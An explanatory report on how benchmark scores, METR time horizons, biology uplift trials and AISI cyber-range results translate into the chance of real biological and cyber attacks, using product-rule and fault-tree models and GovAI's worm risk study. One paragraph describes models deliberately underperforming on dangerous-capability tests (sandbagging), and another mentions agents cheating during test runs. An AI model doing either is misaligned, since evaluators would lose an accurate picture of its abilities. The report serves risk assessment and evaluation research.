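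A task's length is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, replacing the straight line in log₂(t) with a flexible curve. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then climbed steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The curve also predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than the straight line did.

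The same model can have a very different horizon outside software. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) estimates that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Epoch AI cites OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks that take humans a median of about 112 seconds. The best systems at the time of writing solved a little over 40% of them, even though their software horizons were far longer than two minutes. A horizon measured on software tasks is therefore weak evidence about performance in other areas, such as laboratory work.

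Even within software and research, the tasks in METR's suite are cleaner than most jobs, with full instructions and automatic scoring. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with what OpenAI and Google observed in their own work. For the best models of September 2026, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours at 80% reliability, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and so implies an estimate of about 12 minutes. Part of the gap may come from impossible tasks, an objection Naam discusses. If a fifth of a company's tasks are impossible, no model can complete more than 80% of the whole set. Still, real attacks are probably closer to messy office work than to a test suite, so a benchmark horizon is more likely to overstate an agent's chance of success than to understate it.

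### Where the score itself goes wrong

All of this assumes the recorded score is accurate, but the way evaluators run and mark a test can change the score substantially.

Researchers have disputed whether larger language models acquire some skills, such as multi-digit arithmetic, all at once. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these apparent jumps came from all-or-nothing marking. Suppose an answer has five symbols and all must be right. A model that gets each symbol right half the time gives a fully correct answer 3% of the time. At 80% per symbol it reaches 33%, and at 95% it reaches 77%. The score rises sharply even if accuracy per symbol improves smoothly. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit instead, the jumps mostly disappeared.

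Others replied that people often want exact answers. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues also found in 2024 that on some tasks models did no better than guessing until their general prediction error fell below a certain point, even with smoother scoring. Exact answers matter a lot for risk, because attack code that is 95% correct may not run at all. All-or-nothing scoring can therefore be the right measure of danger, though partial credit gives better early warning.

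The number of tries a model gets affects its score as much as the marking does. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks (74%) at least once, but only four (21%) reliably, in the same runs. A figure near 74% is more appropriate for an attacker who can see whether an attempt worked and start over, and one closer to 21% for an attacker who gets a single chance.

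A low score can also come from a poor test setup. An agent may lack a tool it needs, run out of tokens, or get instructions that suit another model. METR first tries different setups on a small set of practice tasks, then checks after the test whether the agent had enough room to work. It also looks for runs in which the agent cheated, which would raise the score. By contrast, Ho and Berg found that developers' reports often leave out how testers drew out a model's abilities and whether they tried hard enough. If a better setup raises ability by one unit, a 50% chance of success becomes 73% and a 5% chance becomes 12%, so weak testing can hide more than half of a small risk.

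Models that recognize a test pose a more awkward problem, because better tools don't fix it. A model that behaves differently under evaluation could score below its real ability. In 2024, Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed that models instructed to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge could do so while keeping their scores on harmless tests. This doesn't show that models do it unprompted, but it does mean that a low score is reassuring only if the evaluator has some reason to think the model was trying.

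Saturation, at the other end of the scale, makes ability estimates less precise. In item response theory, a question gives the most information about a model when its difficulty is close to the model's ability, as *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) explains. With k at 1, the standard error of an ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the sum of p(1−p) over all the questions. This is 0.2 units for 100 questions that a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and about 0.7 units if the chance is 98%. If a model in the second case has an estimated 50% chance of completing some harder attack task, two standard errors either way gives a range of about 20% to 80%.

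By 2026, METR's older task suite could no longer measure the strongest models' horizons precisely. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *How to game the METR plot* had already pointed out that only 14 tasks lay in the range of lengths that then mattered, so one or two extra successes could noticeably lengthen a horizon. Small modeling choices also began to affect the estimates. In a March note, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its fitting method lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less. METR's website now warns that measurements above 16 hours on this suite are unreliable.

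The trend is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off. On GPT-5's curve, an error of that size would change a 50% chance of completing a task to anything from 34% to 66%. This hardly matters for forecasting when the next doubling will come, but it matters a lot for estimating the chance that today's model completes a given attack task.

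Sun and colleagues prove that if a model improves only within a range of difficulty that contains no questions, no number of repeated runs can reliably detect the improvement. They fill such gaps by rewriting existing questions to a chosen difficulty, and three additions per benchmark cut the combined size of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%. Measuring improvement beyond the hardest question instead requires writing harder tasks and finding people to time on them. Cotra, who works at METR, doubted in March 2026 that her colleagues could do this fast enough to keep up with the models for the rest of the year.

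## What trials with people show about test scores

In most of those tests, the AI models worked alone. In a biological attack, someone would have to ask the model the right questions and then do the laboratory work by hand, so they might not benefit from everything the model can do. Uplift trials measure how much a model improves people's performance. Two trials published in February 2026, one on computer tasks and the other in a laboratory, got very different results with nearly the same models.

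### The two trials

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on biology problems that can be done at a computer. The eight task sets included the VCT, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Ten people without a science background answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between AI access and the internet alone. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program. They did the long coding tasks, usually one each, either with or without AI.

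Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. That is only about a 3.5-fold rise, so the 4.16 is probably an odds ratio or an average adjusted for the mix of tasks. Four of the task sets also had scores from experts who used only the internet, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three.

Only ten participants answered all the written and multiple-choice questions, so these figures depend heavily on a few people. Participants also knew whether they had AI. Most of those ten earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers, so when they didn't have AI, they may have tried less hard on questions that looked hopeless.

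Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the laboratory trial between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience, while earlier laboratory studies, such as *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), had ten or fewer. The organizers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

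All the participants had a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions, but no training beyond a safety course and a short introduction to AI. They had to work out for themselves how to do each task and which materials to use. The staff who judged their samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a relatively safe virus that can't reproduce by itself. Together, these tasks resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people in the AI group completed all three, as did five in the internet group.

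| | Computer tasks | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 | 153 |
| Time allowed | Up to 13 hours per task | 156 hours over eight weeks |
| Main AI models | o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 | o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5, Gemini 2.5, Claude 4; later GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Outcome | Accuracy of answers | All three core tasks completed |
| Internet only | About 5% | 6.6% |
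| With AI | Over 17% | 5.2% |
| Ratio (95% interval) | 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

Safeguards probably don't explain the difference either. Active Site's participants used models with the safety filters off, and about 90% of participants in the computer trial said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite safeguards.

### What the laboratory result rules out

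The ratio of 0.79 comes from nine people. If five had finished with AI and four without, it would have been 1.23.

The interval, from 0.24 to 2.62, is more informative. If 6.6% of novices finish with the internet alone, it implies that between 1.6% and 17% would finish with AI. That makes a fourfold improvement like the one on computer tasks unlikely, but a doubling is still quite possible. Hong and colleagues calculate that, because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

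Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for the separate tasks.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. It estimates a 1.42-fold improvement with AI on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and a probability of about 86% that AI helps at all. They chose this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, so it is less reliable than a planned one.

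The clearest sign of a benefit is in cell culture. If AI made no difference, a gap that large in its favor would occur about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider: 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without it, a difference that would occur by chance 2.5% of the time. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. But with several tasks to compare, one might well show a benefit this large by chance, and excluding people who dropped out makes the two groups less comparable.

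The AI group was also ahead on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. These comparisons are not independent, because participants had to complete the earlier steps in a task to reach the later ones, so the result is weaker evidence than it looks.

The result for the whole sequence is compatible with a real benefit in cell culture, where the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high with AI. The same increase in odds would raise completion of all three core tasks from 6.6% to about 11%, or three or four extra people in a group of 77. The gain is small because 6.6% is near the flat bottom of the logistic curve, and a trial of this size would usually fail to detect it.

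An analyst modeling the effect of AI on risk would do better to enter the whole interval from the laboratory trial and see how much the answer changes. Entering only 0.79 would imply that chatbots make novices less dangerous, while the 4.16 from the computer tasks is well above what the laboratory trial supports.

The 6.6% is also evidence about the baseline risk. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, notes in a post for METR (2026) that experts had disagreed about what novices could do without AI. But the figure isn't the chance that a novice could build a weapon, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and never asked anyone to combine the tasks into a single project.

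### Why AI helped less in the laboratory

Hands-on skill is the obvious explanation, but it fits only some of the results. Biologists often call this skill tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people pick up through practice and find hard to write down. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits because a video can show a technique that text can only describe. But cell culture also takes plenty of technique, and it was the core task on which novices did best and AI seemed to help most. AI gave no visible help with completing the cloning task, where participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list.

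Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the cloning task. They found that many of the 56 people whom the original analysis had counted as choosing the right materials had requested extra pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Hands-on work had seemed to be the main obstacle because only 12 of the 56 succeeded.

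| AI group, cloning task | People |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Final attempt used the wrong DNA or method | 31 |
| Had a workable plan but failed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, and 41% of them succeeded. The models had often given wrong advice about which materials to use. Bad plans account for nearly twice as many failures as poor execution of good plans, although some of the 31 people with a bad plan would no doubt have failed in the lab anyway. The people with good plans may also have been more skilled at lab work.

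In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that people use the term "tacit knowledge" for skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. The estimates come from the experience of SecureBio's scientists, not from a trial. If they are about right, eight weeks was enough time to learn to pipette but far too little to learn to fix a failed experiment, unless the AI could diagnose the failure.

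Novices also didn't get all the help the models could give. In the computer trial, models working alone often did better than the novices using them. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model, and some hardly used AI at all. But Hong and colleagues found no significant link between how much people used AI and their success in cell culture. By the end of the trial, the AI group considered AI less helpful than they had near the start, while the internet group had become more convinced that AI would have helped them.

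*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review, suggests that people with basic university training may gain more from the same model than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. If so, the same benchmark score could mean little uplift for a novice attacker and a lot for a trained one. METR warns that trials with teams of experts will be much harder to run, partly because success is harder to define in new research than in an established procedure.

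Part of the gap between tests and real work appears before any laboratory work begins. *LABBench2* (2026), a biology benchmark, makes an older set of tests more realistic by asking for open-ended answers and requiring models to find or read the relevant files. Accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on the original tests, depending on the model. *Five things (July 2, 2026)* (2026) reports a similar result from RAND, a research institute that tested whether seven AI agents could choose the right biology software. Many were right about 80% of the time when the question described what the software should do, but all did worse when the same choice came up within a realistic project.

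The difficulty of the tasks and the time limit may have hidden some of the benefit of AI, because there is little room for a difference between groups when nearly everyone fails (a floor effect). The organizers had planned for success rates of 40% with AI and 19% without, and the experts and forecasters surveyed by Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* also expected far more people to finish. The organizers cut the amount of virus required to a fifth of the original figure before they knew who had been using AI, but fewer than one in five participants passed in either group.

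With more time, the AI group's lead on the early steps might have turned into completed tasks, or both groups might have got stuck at the same step. Real attackers can take longer than eight weeks, but they also have to find their own laboratory. Righetti's post leaves open whether trials like this one overestimate or underestimate the real effect.

### Newer models

There appears to be no published laboratory trial with 2026 models, so it is still unknown whether the gap has narrowed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, from September 2026, still relies on the mid-2025 trial for its evidence on novices in the laboratory. Anthropic's virology trial with Claude Mythos Preview used a newer model but graded written plans, not laboratory work.

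The indirect evidence suggests that newer models would help more with planning. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that the 2025 models performed much worse on badly written questions. Suppose better advice had given all 60 people who requested materials for the cloning task a workable plan, and 41% of them had succeeded. That would be about 25 people, or 32% of the AI group instead of 16%. Even on this optimistic assumption, the AI group's success rate would have been less than double the internet group's 18%. For a larger effect, AI would have to get more people started or improve their work in the lab.

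Laboratory robots could do some of the bench work. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on biology tasks that need software skills, includes an experiment in which o4-mini wrote the instructions for a liquid-handling robot. The robot assembled DNA in all three runs. Active Site's participants also had access to o4-mini, so a model that did little for novices working by hand could still be useful to someone with the right machine. The experiment had only three runs and no comparison group, so it doesn't measure uplift.

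Findings about what models can't do tend to go out of date quickly. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 published findings about language models on models released up to September 2026. The original effect had largely disappeared in 44% of cases and weakened in another 34%. Most of the effects that disappeared were model failures, such as miscounting letters or inventing references. The laboratory result also depends on people's manual skills, which won't have changed much since 2025, so it may last longer than a typical finding about models alone.

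Repeating the laboratory trial is slow. It took four people more than a year, four new frontier models came out while it was running, and the results appeared six months after it ended. METR puts its cost at $1.9 million, comparable to that of a major biology benchmark. Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year to check what benchmark scores mean, and using benchmarks to assess models released between trials. Adding another model to an existing trial costs relatively little. The proposal depends on developers being able to tighten safeguards after a worrying result, which is not possible once anyone can download the model.

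### Single exercises and whole networks

In cybersecurity, testers can compare isolated skills with a complete attack much faster, because the AI can carry out both without human help. The AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in one system, and cyber ranges, which simulate whole networks. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a weakly defended company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

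AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports results from April 2026. The model succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level exercises but completed all 32 steps of the attack in only 3 of 10 runs, with an average of 22 steps per run. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives a slightly lower exercise score for Mythos Preview in a later comparison.

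| Model | Expert exercises | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 2 of 10 |

An analyst who treated the exercise score as the chance of a complete attack would have greatly overestimated that chance for all three models. The exact relationship is less certain, because 3 successes in 10 are consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. The result also depends on how many tokens (small pieces of text) each run is allowed. AISI stopped each run at 100 million tokens, when Mythos Preview was still making progress.

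The gap closed within months, as AISI found when it tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. The new version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. That rise could be luck, but the new version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial system that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of a model can therefore be more dangerous even if it has the same name.

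By December, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra were succeeding in every completed run on the more secure Zero Energy network. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 out of 11 completed runs, and that an unrelated technical fault stopped a twelfth. Anyone who had discounted exercise scores by half or more based on the spring results would have badly underestimated the new models.

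The remaining gap is between simulated networks and real ones. AISI said in April that its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and that the model started with access to the network. Zero Energy also had no defenders during its test. AISI plans to build ranges with live monitoring and incident response, which would test whether models can still succeed when a security team is trying to stop them.

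## Attacks that need every step to succeed

Taking over The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, requires 32 steps. A model that completes 31 of them has not taken over the network, although it would score 97% on a measure that counts steps. Many serious attacks, in biology as well as in computing, also need every step to succeed, so a risk estimate depends heavily on how the chances of success at each step combine.

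### The product rule

Suppose 1,000 attackers begin an attack that has two steps. If 80% complete the first step, 800 go on to the second, and if 80% of those complete it, 640 finish. The chance of finishing is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, and every further step of the same difficulty removes another fifth of the attackers who are left. For n necessary steps,

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the chance of completing a step for an attacker who has already completed the earlier ones. An evaluator who measures the steps separately can multiply the results only if the steps are independent, an assumption that Touzet and colleagues say published estimates tend not to examine.

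If all n steps have the same chance of success, p, then P = pⁿ and the slope of the curve is n × pⁿ⁻¹. The table gives the results for ten steps.

| Chance at each step | Chance of the whole attack | Points gained overall per extra point at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.02 |
| 80% | 11% | 1.3 |
| 90% | 35% | 3.9 |
| 99% | 90% | 9.1 |

The chance that the whole attack succeeds stays almost flat until the individual steps become fairly reliable, and then it climbs steeply. An analyst who drew a straight line through the results for 50% and 80% reliability per step would predict a 17% chance of success at 99%, when the true figure is 90%.

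In longer chains, the steep part of the curve is even closer to 100% success per step. If a model had the same chance of success at each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, it would need 97.9% per step to finish half its runs. At 96.3% it would finish 30% of them, as the first version of Claude Mythos Preview did, and at 98.4% it would finish 60%, like the newer version. An improvement of about two percentage points per step would be enough to explain the difference.

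Counting completed steps gives a very different picture from counting completed attacks. In AISI's test, the first version of Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, or 69% of the total. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16, or 50%, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Yet Mythos Preview sometimes took over the whole network, and Opus 4.6 never did.

### Bottlenecks

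The steps of a real attack are rarely equally hard. If an attacker has a 90% chance of succeeding at each of nine steps and a 1% chance at the other, the chance of completing the attack is 0.9⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.4%. The table compares two ways an AI system might help.

| Change | Average score over the ten steps | Chance of the whole attack | Increase in that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 0.39% | |
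| The nine easier steps rise to 100% | 90% | 1% | 2.6-fold |
| The hard step rises to 50% | 86% | 19% | 50-fold |

The model that perfects the nine easier steps gets the higher average score, but the other model is about 19 times as dangerous. If the test leaves out the hard step, as a written biology test leaves out laboratory work, the 50-fold increase doesn't affect the score.

The chance that the whole attack succeeds can never be higher than the chance of completing its hardest step, however good the attacker is at everything else. Raising one step's chance of success from p to 100% can multiply the overall chance by at most 1/p, which is 100 for a step at 1% and about 1.1 for a step at 90%. In Active Site's laboratory trial, AI seemed to help most with cell culture, but 55% of the internet group managed that step anyway. Even perfect help with cell culture would have raised the share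 of people who finished all three core tasks by a factor of at most about 1.8.

Once the hardest step becomes easier, improvements to the other steps matter more. If the hard step has a 1% chance of success, perfecting the other nine raises the chance that the whole attack succeeds by 0.6 percentage points, compared with 31 points if the hard step has a 50% chance. An ability that testers had good reason to ignore in one model can therefore be important in the next, even if that ability hasn't changed.

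### Alternative routes and repeated attempts

There is often more than one way to complete a step. If an attacker can try several independent routes, the step fails only when all of them fail, so the chance of success is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

An attacker who tries three independent routes, with success chances of 5%, 10% and 20%, has a 32% chance that at least one works. An attacker with time for only one has a 20% chance if they know which is best, and 12% if they pick at random.

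If AI help raises the weakest route's chance of success from 5% to 15%, the overall chance rises from 32% to 39% for the attacker who tries every route, and from 12% to 15% for the one who picks at random. The attacker who already knew the best route gains nothing until the improved route's chance passes 20%.

An attacker can also get past a bottleneck without any improvement in AI, by finding another way to complete the step. In the ten-step example, suppose the attacker finds a seller for the item they had only a 1% chance of making, and the purchase has a 20% chance of succeeding. The chance that the whole attack succeeds then rises from 0.4% to 8%.

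Repeated attempts follow the same formula, with every route equally likely to work:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A ten-step attack in which each step succeeds 80% of the time works 11% of the time, but ten attempts give a 68% chance of at least one success and twenty give 90%. If each step succeeds 50% of the time, ten attempts give only a 1% chance, and reaching a 50% chance takes about 700. As a rule of thumb, retries remove most of the protection that a long chain provides once the number of attempts reaches 1/p, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The chance of at least one success is then about 63%.

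Retries help far more when a failure doesn't send the attacker back to the beginning. Five tries at a step with a 50% chance of success give a 97% chance of completing it. An attack with ten such steps, and up to five tries at each, has a 73% chance of success and takes at most 50 tries at individual steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* shows that models get further through The Last Ones with more tokens. Retries may partly explain this, since a model with tokens left can go back to a step that failed.

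All of this assumes that success depends partly on luck. If one attacker in ten can always carry out an attack and the other nine never can, the average chance of success is 10% whether each attacker tries once or a hundred times.

It also assumes that failures do the attacker little harm. Take an attack that works 10% of the time, where each failure carries a 20% risk of getting the attacker caught. Each attempt succeeds 10% of the time and gets the attacker caught 18% of the time (20% of the 90% that fail). Otherwise, the attacker tries again. The chance of succeeding before getting caught is 10/(10 + 18), or 36%. Without the risk of capture, an attacker who kept trying would almost certainly succeed. Defenders who can't make an attack harder can still make it much less likely to succeed by noticing the failures.

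A long chain of required steps gives much better protection in a laboratory than on a network without defenders. A novice in a laboratory can work for eight weeks without completing one core task, while another run against the network may cost only $50.

### Fault trees and the O-ring model

Engineers draw these combinations as fault trees. As Murray and colleagues explain, the analyst starts from an unwanted "top event" and traces it back to its causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes that are each enough alone. If the causes are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities at an AND gate and uses the formula for alternative routes at an OR gate. An event tree instead runs from a first event to its possible outcomes. Some cyberattack models take their steps from the non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' methods.

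A fault tree also gives the minimal cut sets, which Jackson and colleagues describe as the critical pathways to failure. Each is a set of events that together cause the top event, with every event in the set needed to do so. The attack with nine easy steps and one hard one has a single minimal cut set, containing all ten. Adding the seller creates a second, in which the purchase replaces the hard step. Defenders can stop both versions of the attack by blocking any one of the nine shared steps. If they block only the hard step, an attacker can still make the purchase.

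People have applied fault trees to AI for at least a decade. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) used them to map how a superintelligent system might cause a disaster. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) warned that they may be too simple for catastrophic AI risks, where events interact and don't simply happen or fail to happen. A fault tree can also be missing a branch. If nobody thinks of the seller, the estimate in the example is too low by a factor of about 20, however careful the other estimates are.

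Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built an economic theory on the product rule. The name refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the O-rings, malfunctioned. Kremer's formula for the expected output of a firm with n tasks is

output = kᵅ × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

Each q is the average share of the product's value that remains after one worker's task. The amount of capital is k, α sets how strongly output depends on it, and B is the output per worker with one unit of capital and no mistakes. With ten tasks and the same capital, a firm whose workers all have a q of 0.95 produces 1.7 times as much as one whose workers all have a q of 0.90.

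In this model, a group of unskilled attackers can't replace one person who has the skill they lack, though they make more attempts if they work separately.

The model also implies that skill at one task adds most when the other workers are skilled too. Suppose AI raises an attacker's chance of success at one of ten steps from 20% to 60%. A group with a 95% chance at each of the other nine steps goes from 13% to 38% overall, while a group with a 50% chance at each goes from 0.04% to 0.12%. Both groups' chances triple, but nearly all the added danger comes from the skilled group, so an uplift trial with novices could miss most of it.

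Kremer also considers work done in stages, where someone can spot a mistake before others waste effort on a spoiled product. Rembrandt's assistants painted most of a figure, and he added the face and hands only if their work was good enough. An attacker who can check each stage wastes less on each failure and can retry more times. An AI system that is good at diagnosing failed steps could therefore raise the risk without improving anyone's chance of getting a step right the first time.

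*Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, a later model of economic development, includes both AND and OR cases. A problem at any point can cut output substantially when production needs all its inputs together (AND), while the most productive producers matter most when buyers can easily switch between products (OR). Similarly, an attack's success depends mainly on the weakest step when every step is necessary, and mainly on the best route when the attacker can choose among several.

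### GovAI's study of computer worms

Halstead and Righetti (2026), of the AI governance non-profit GovAI, estimated how the risk from computer worms would change if AI removed the bottleneck that limits it. Worms are malicious software that spreads between computers by itself, and *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* covers those that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data.

They identify the bottleneck as developing an "elite exploit". An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. They define an elite exploit as one that lets an attacker run code remotely with a high level of control, needs no action by the user, and works on more than 10 million systems.

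The best evidence for this comes from April 2017, when a hacking group leaked several elite exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed. Within two and a half months, North Korea had used them in a worm called WannaCry and Russia had used them in another called NotPetya. The dataset that Halstead and Righetti use contains no other major worm attack since 2009. According to press reports, the agency's analysts spent nearly a year developing the main exploit, while the component that locks or wipes files now typically sells for about $1,000.

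Prices for the exploits also suggest that few people can make them. Brokers pay millions of dollars for an elite exploit, and the price would collapse if tens of thousands of ordinary hackers could make one. Individuals launched many worms between 1998 and 2005, before security improved, so a lack of willing attackers doesn't explain why worms became rare.

The other steps are not easy, though. After the leak, anyone could download the exploits, but Halstead and Righetti know of no individual hacker who built a comparably damaging worm before most users had installed the fix. Even WannaCry contained many errors, including an accidental kill switch that halted the attack after seven hours. They estimate that it still caused about $1 billion of damage, so doing a step badly can reduce the harm without preventing the attack.

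The 2017 evidence could also be explained if Russia or North Korea already had elite exploits but preferred to save them for spying, and used leaked ones because those would soon be useless anyway. Reviewers of the study also suggested that an attacker might do similar damage without an elite exploit, by combining several weaker ones or using a worm that relies on some action by users.

#### The risk model

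Halstead and Righetti divide attackers into five classes by resources. For each class, they multiply the chance that a member can build such a worm, the chance that at least one member would be willing to release it within a year, and the damage. The table gives their own median estimates, assuming no further AI progress. The last column is the product of the three before it.

| Attacker | Can develop an elite exploit | Can do the rest | Someone is willing | Yearly chance of an attack |
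|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Professional hacker | 0.1% | 8% | 85% | 0.007% |
| Team of 10 experienced hackers | 6% | 33% | 4% | 0.08% |
| State-level team of 100 | 33% | 100% | 4% | 1.3% |
| State-level team of 1,000 | 95% | 100% | 3% | 2.9% |

An attack by any one class is enough, so the probabilities for each class combine in the same way as those for alternative routes, giving a total of about 4.2% a year. Nearly all of that total comes from states, which have the ability to attack but little reason to.

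If AI raised a professional hacker's chance of developing an elite exploit to 25% and changed nothing else, the chance of an attack by professional hackers would rise 250-fold, to 1.7%, but the total would rise only from 4.2% to 5.8%. The main obstacle would then be the rest of the worm, which a professional hacker has an 8% chance of completing. If AI raised that chance to 50% as well, the total would be about 14%, more than three times the original 4.2%. Halstead and Righetti think a model that could develop elite exploits would probably be good at the remaining tasks too, since both may depend on general coding ability.

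This arithmetic is cruder than the study's own simulations, which use ranges and new estimates for every class. It also treats each class as one attacker. There may be 10,000 to 100,000 professional hackers, and the chance that at least one of them can build a worm is higher than the chance that a randomly chosen hacker can. Halstead and Righetti say that, in retrospect, it might have been better to include the number of attackers as a separate factor.

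The multiplication also omits the use of somebody else's leaked exploit, which is the route both 2017 attacks took. Those two attacks imply a yearly chance of about 13% since 2009, three times the table's figure. Two attacks that followed a single leak are weak evidence of a rate, but omitting a route would make the table's figure too low, which is consistent with the gap.

#### The survey

Halstead and Righetti also surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The first wave, in July and August 2025, had 21 respondents, including 8 experts. The second, in December 2025 and January 2026, had 17, including only 4 experts. They recruited experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the study.

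Respondents estimated the risk first assuming no further AI progress, then assuming a hypothetical test result called "Elite Exploit Uplift". In this scenario, a study at the end of 2025 finds that access to frontier AI enables 25% of moderately skilled individual hackers to develop elite exploits with three months of full-time work. By default, respondents were to assume that anyone could download the model and that it had no safeguards.

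| Median estimate for 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm that does at least $10 billion of damage, with uplift | 41% | 15% |
| Increase over the estimate without uplift | 3.5-fold | 3-fold |
| Expected damage from all such worms, without uplift | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected damage from all such worms, with uplift | $67 billion | $33 billion |

Together, the direct estimates imply a three- to fivefold rise in risk. In the risk model, which counts only the first major attack, the added damage is roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

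The increases deserve more trust than the dollar totals. Halstead and Righetti themselves find the $10 billion and $15 billion implausible, because the record since 2009 suggests about $1 billion a year. But even the increases come from a handful of people answering a hypothetical question, and most of their answers would never be scored. Estimates of some inputs also differed widely. The median superforecaster put the chance that at least one team of ten experienced hackers would be willing to release such a worm at 90%, while the study's own estimate was 4%.

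The survey also estimates the risk only for today's level of ability and for a level at which 25% of moderately skilled hackers can develop elite exploits. A model that enabled only 1% of professional hackers to develop them would still give 100 to 1,000 people that ability, so much of the added risk might arrive well before the 25% mark.

#### Release policies and forecast dates

Halstead and Righetti also asked how different ways of releasing such a model would affect the chance of a $10 billion worm. They compared unrestricted release with two alternatives. In one, the company keeps the model on its own servers, trains it to refuse requests for exploits and guards against attempts to get around the refusals. In the other, selected software companies and security researchers get an unrestricted version four months before everyone else can download it.

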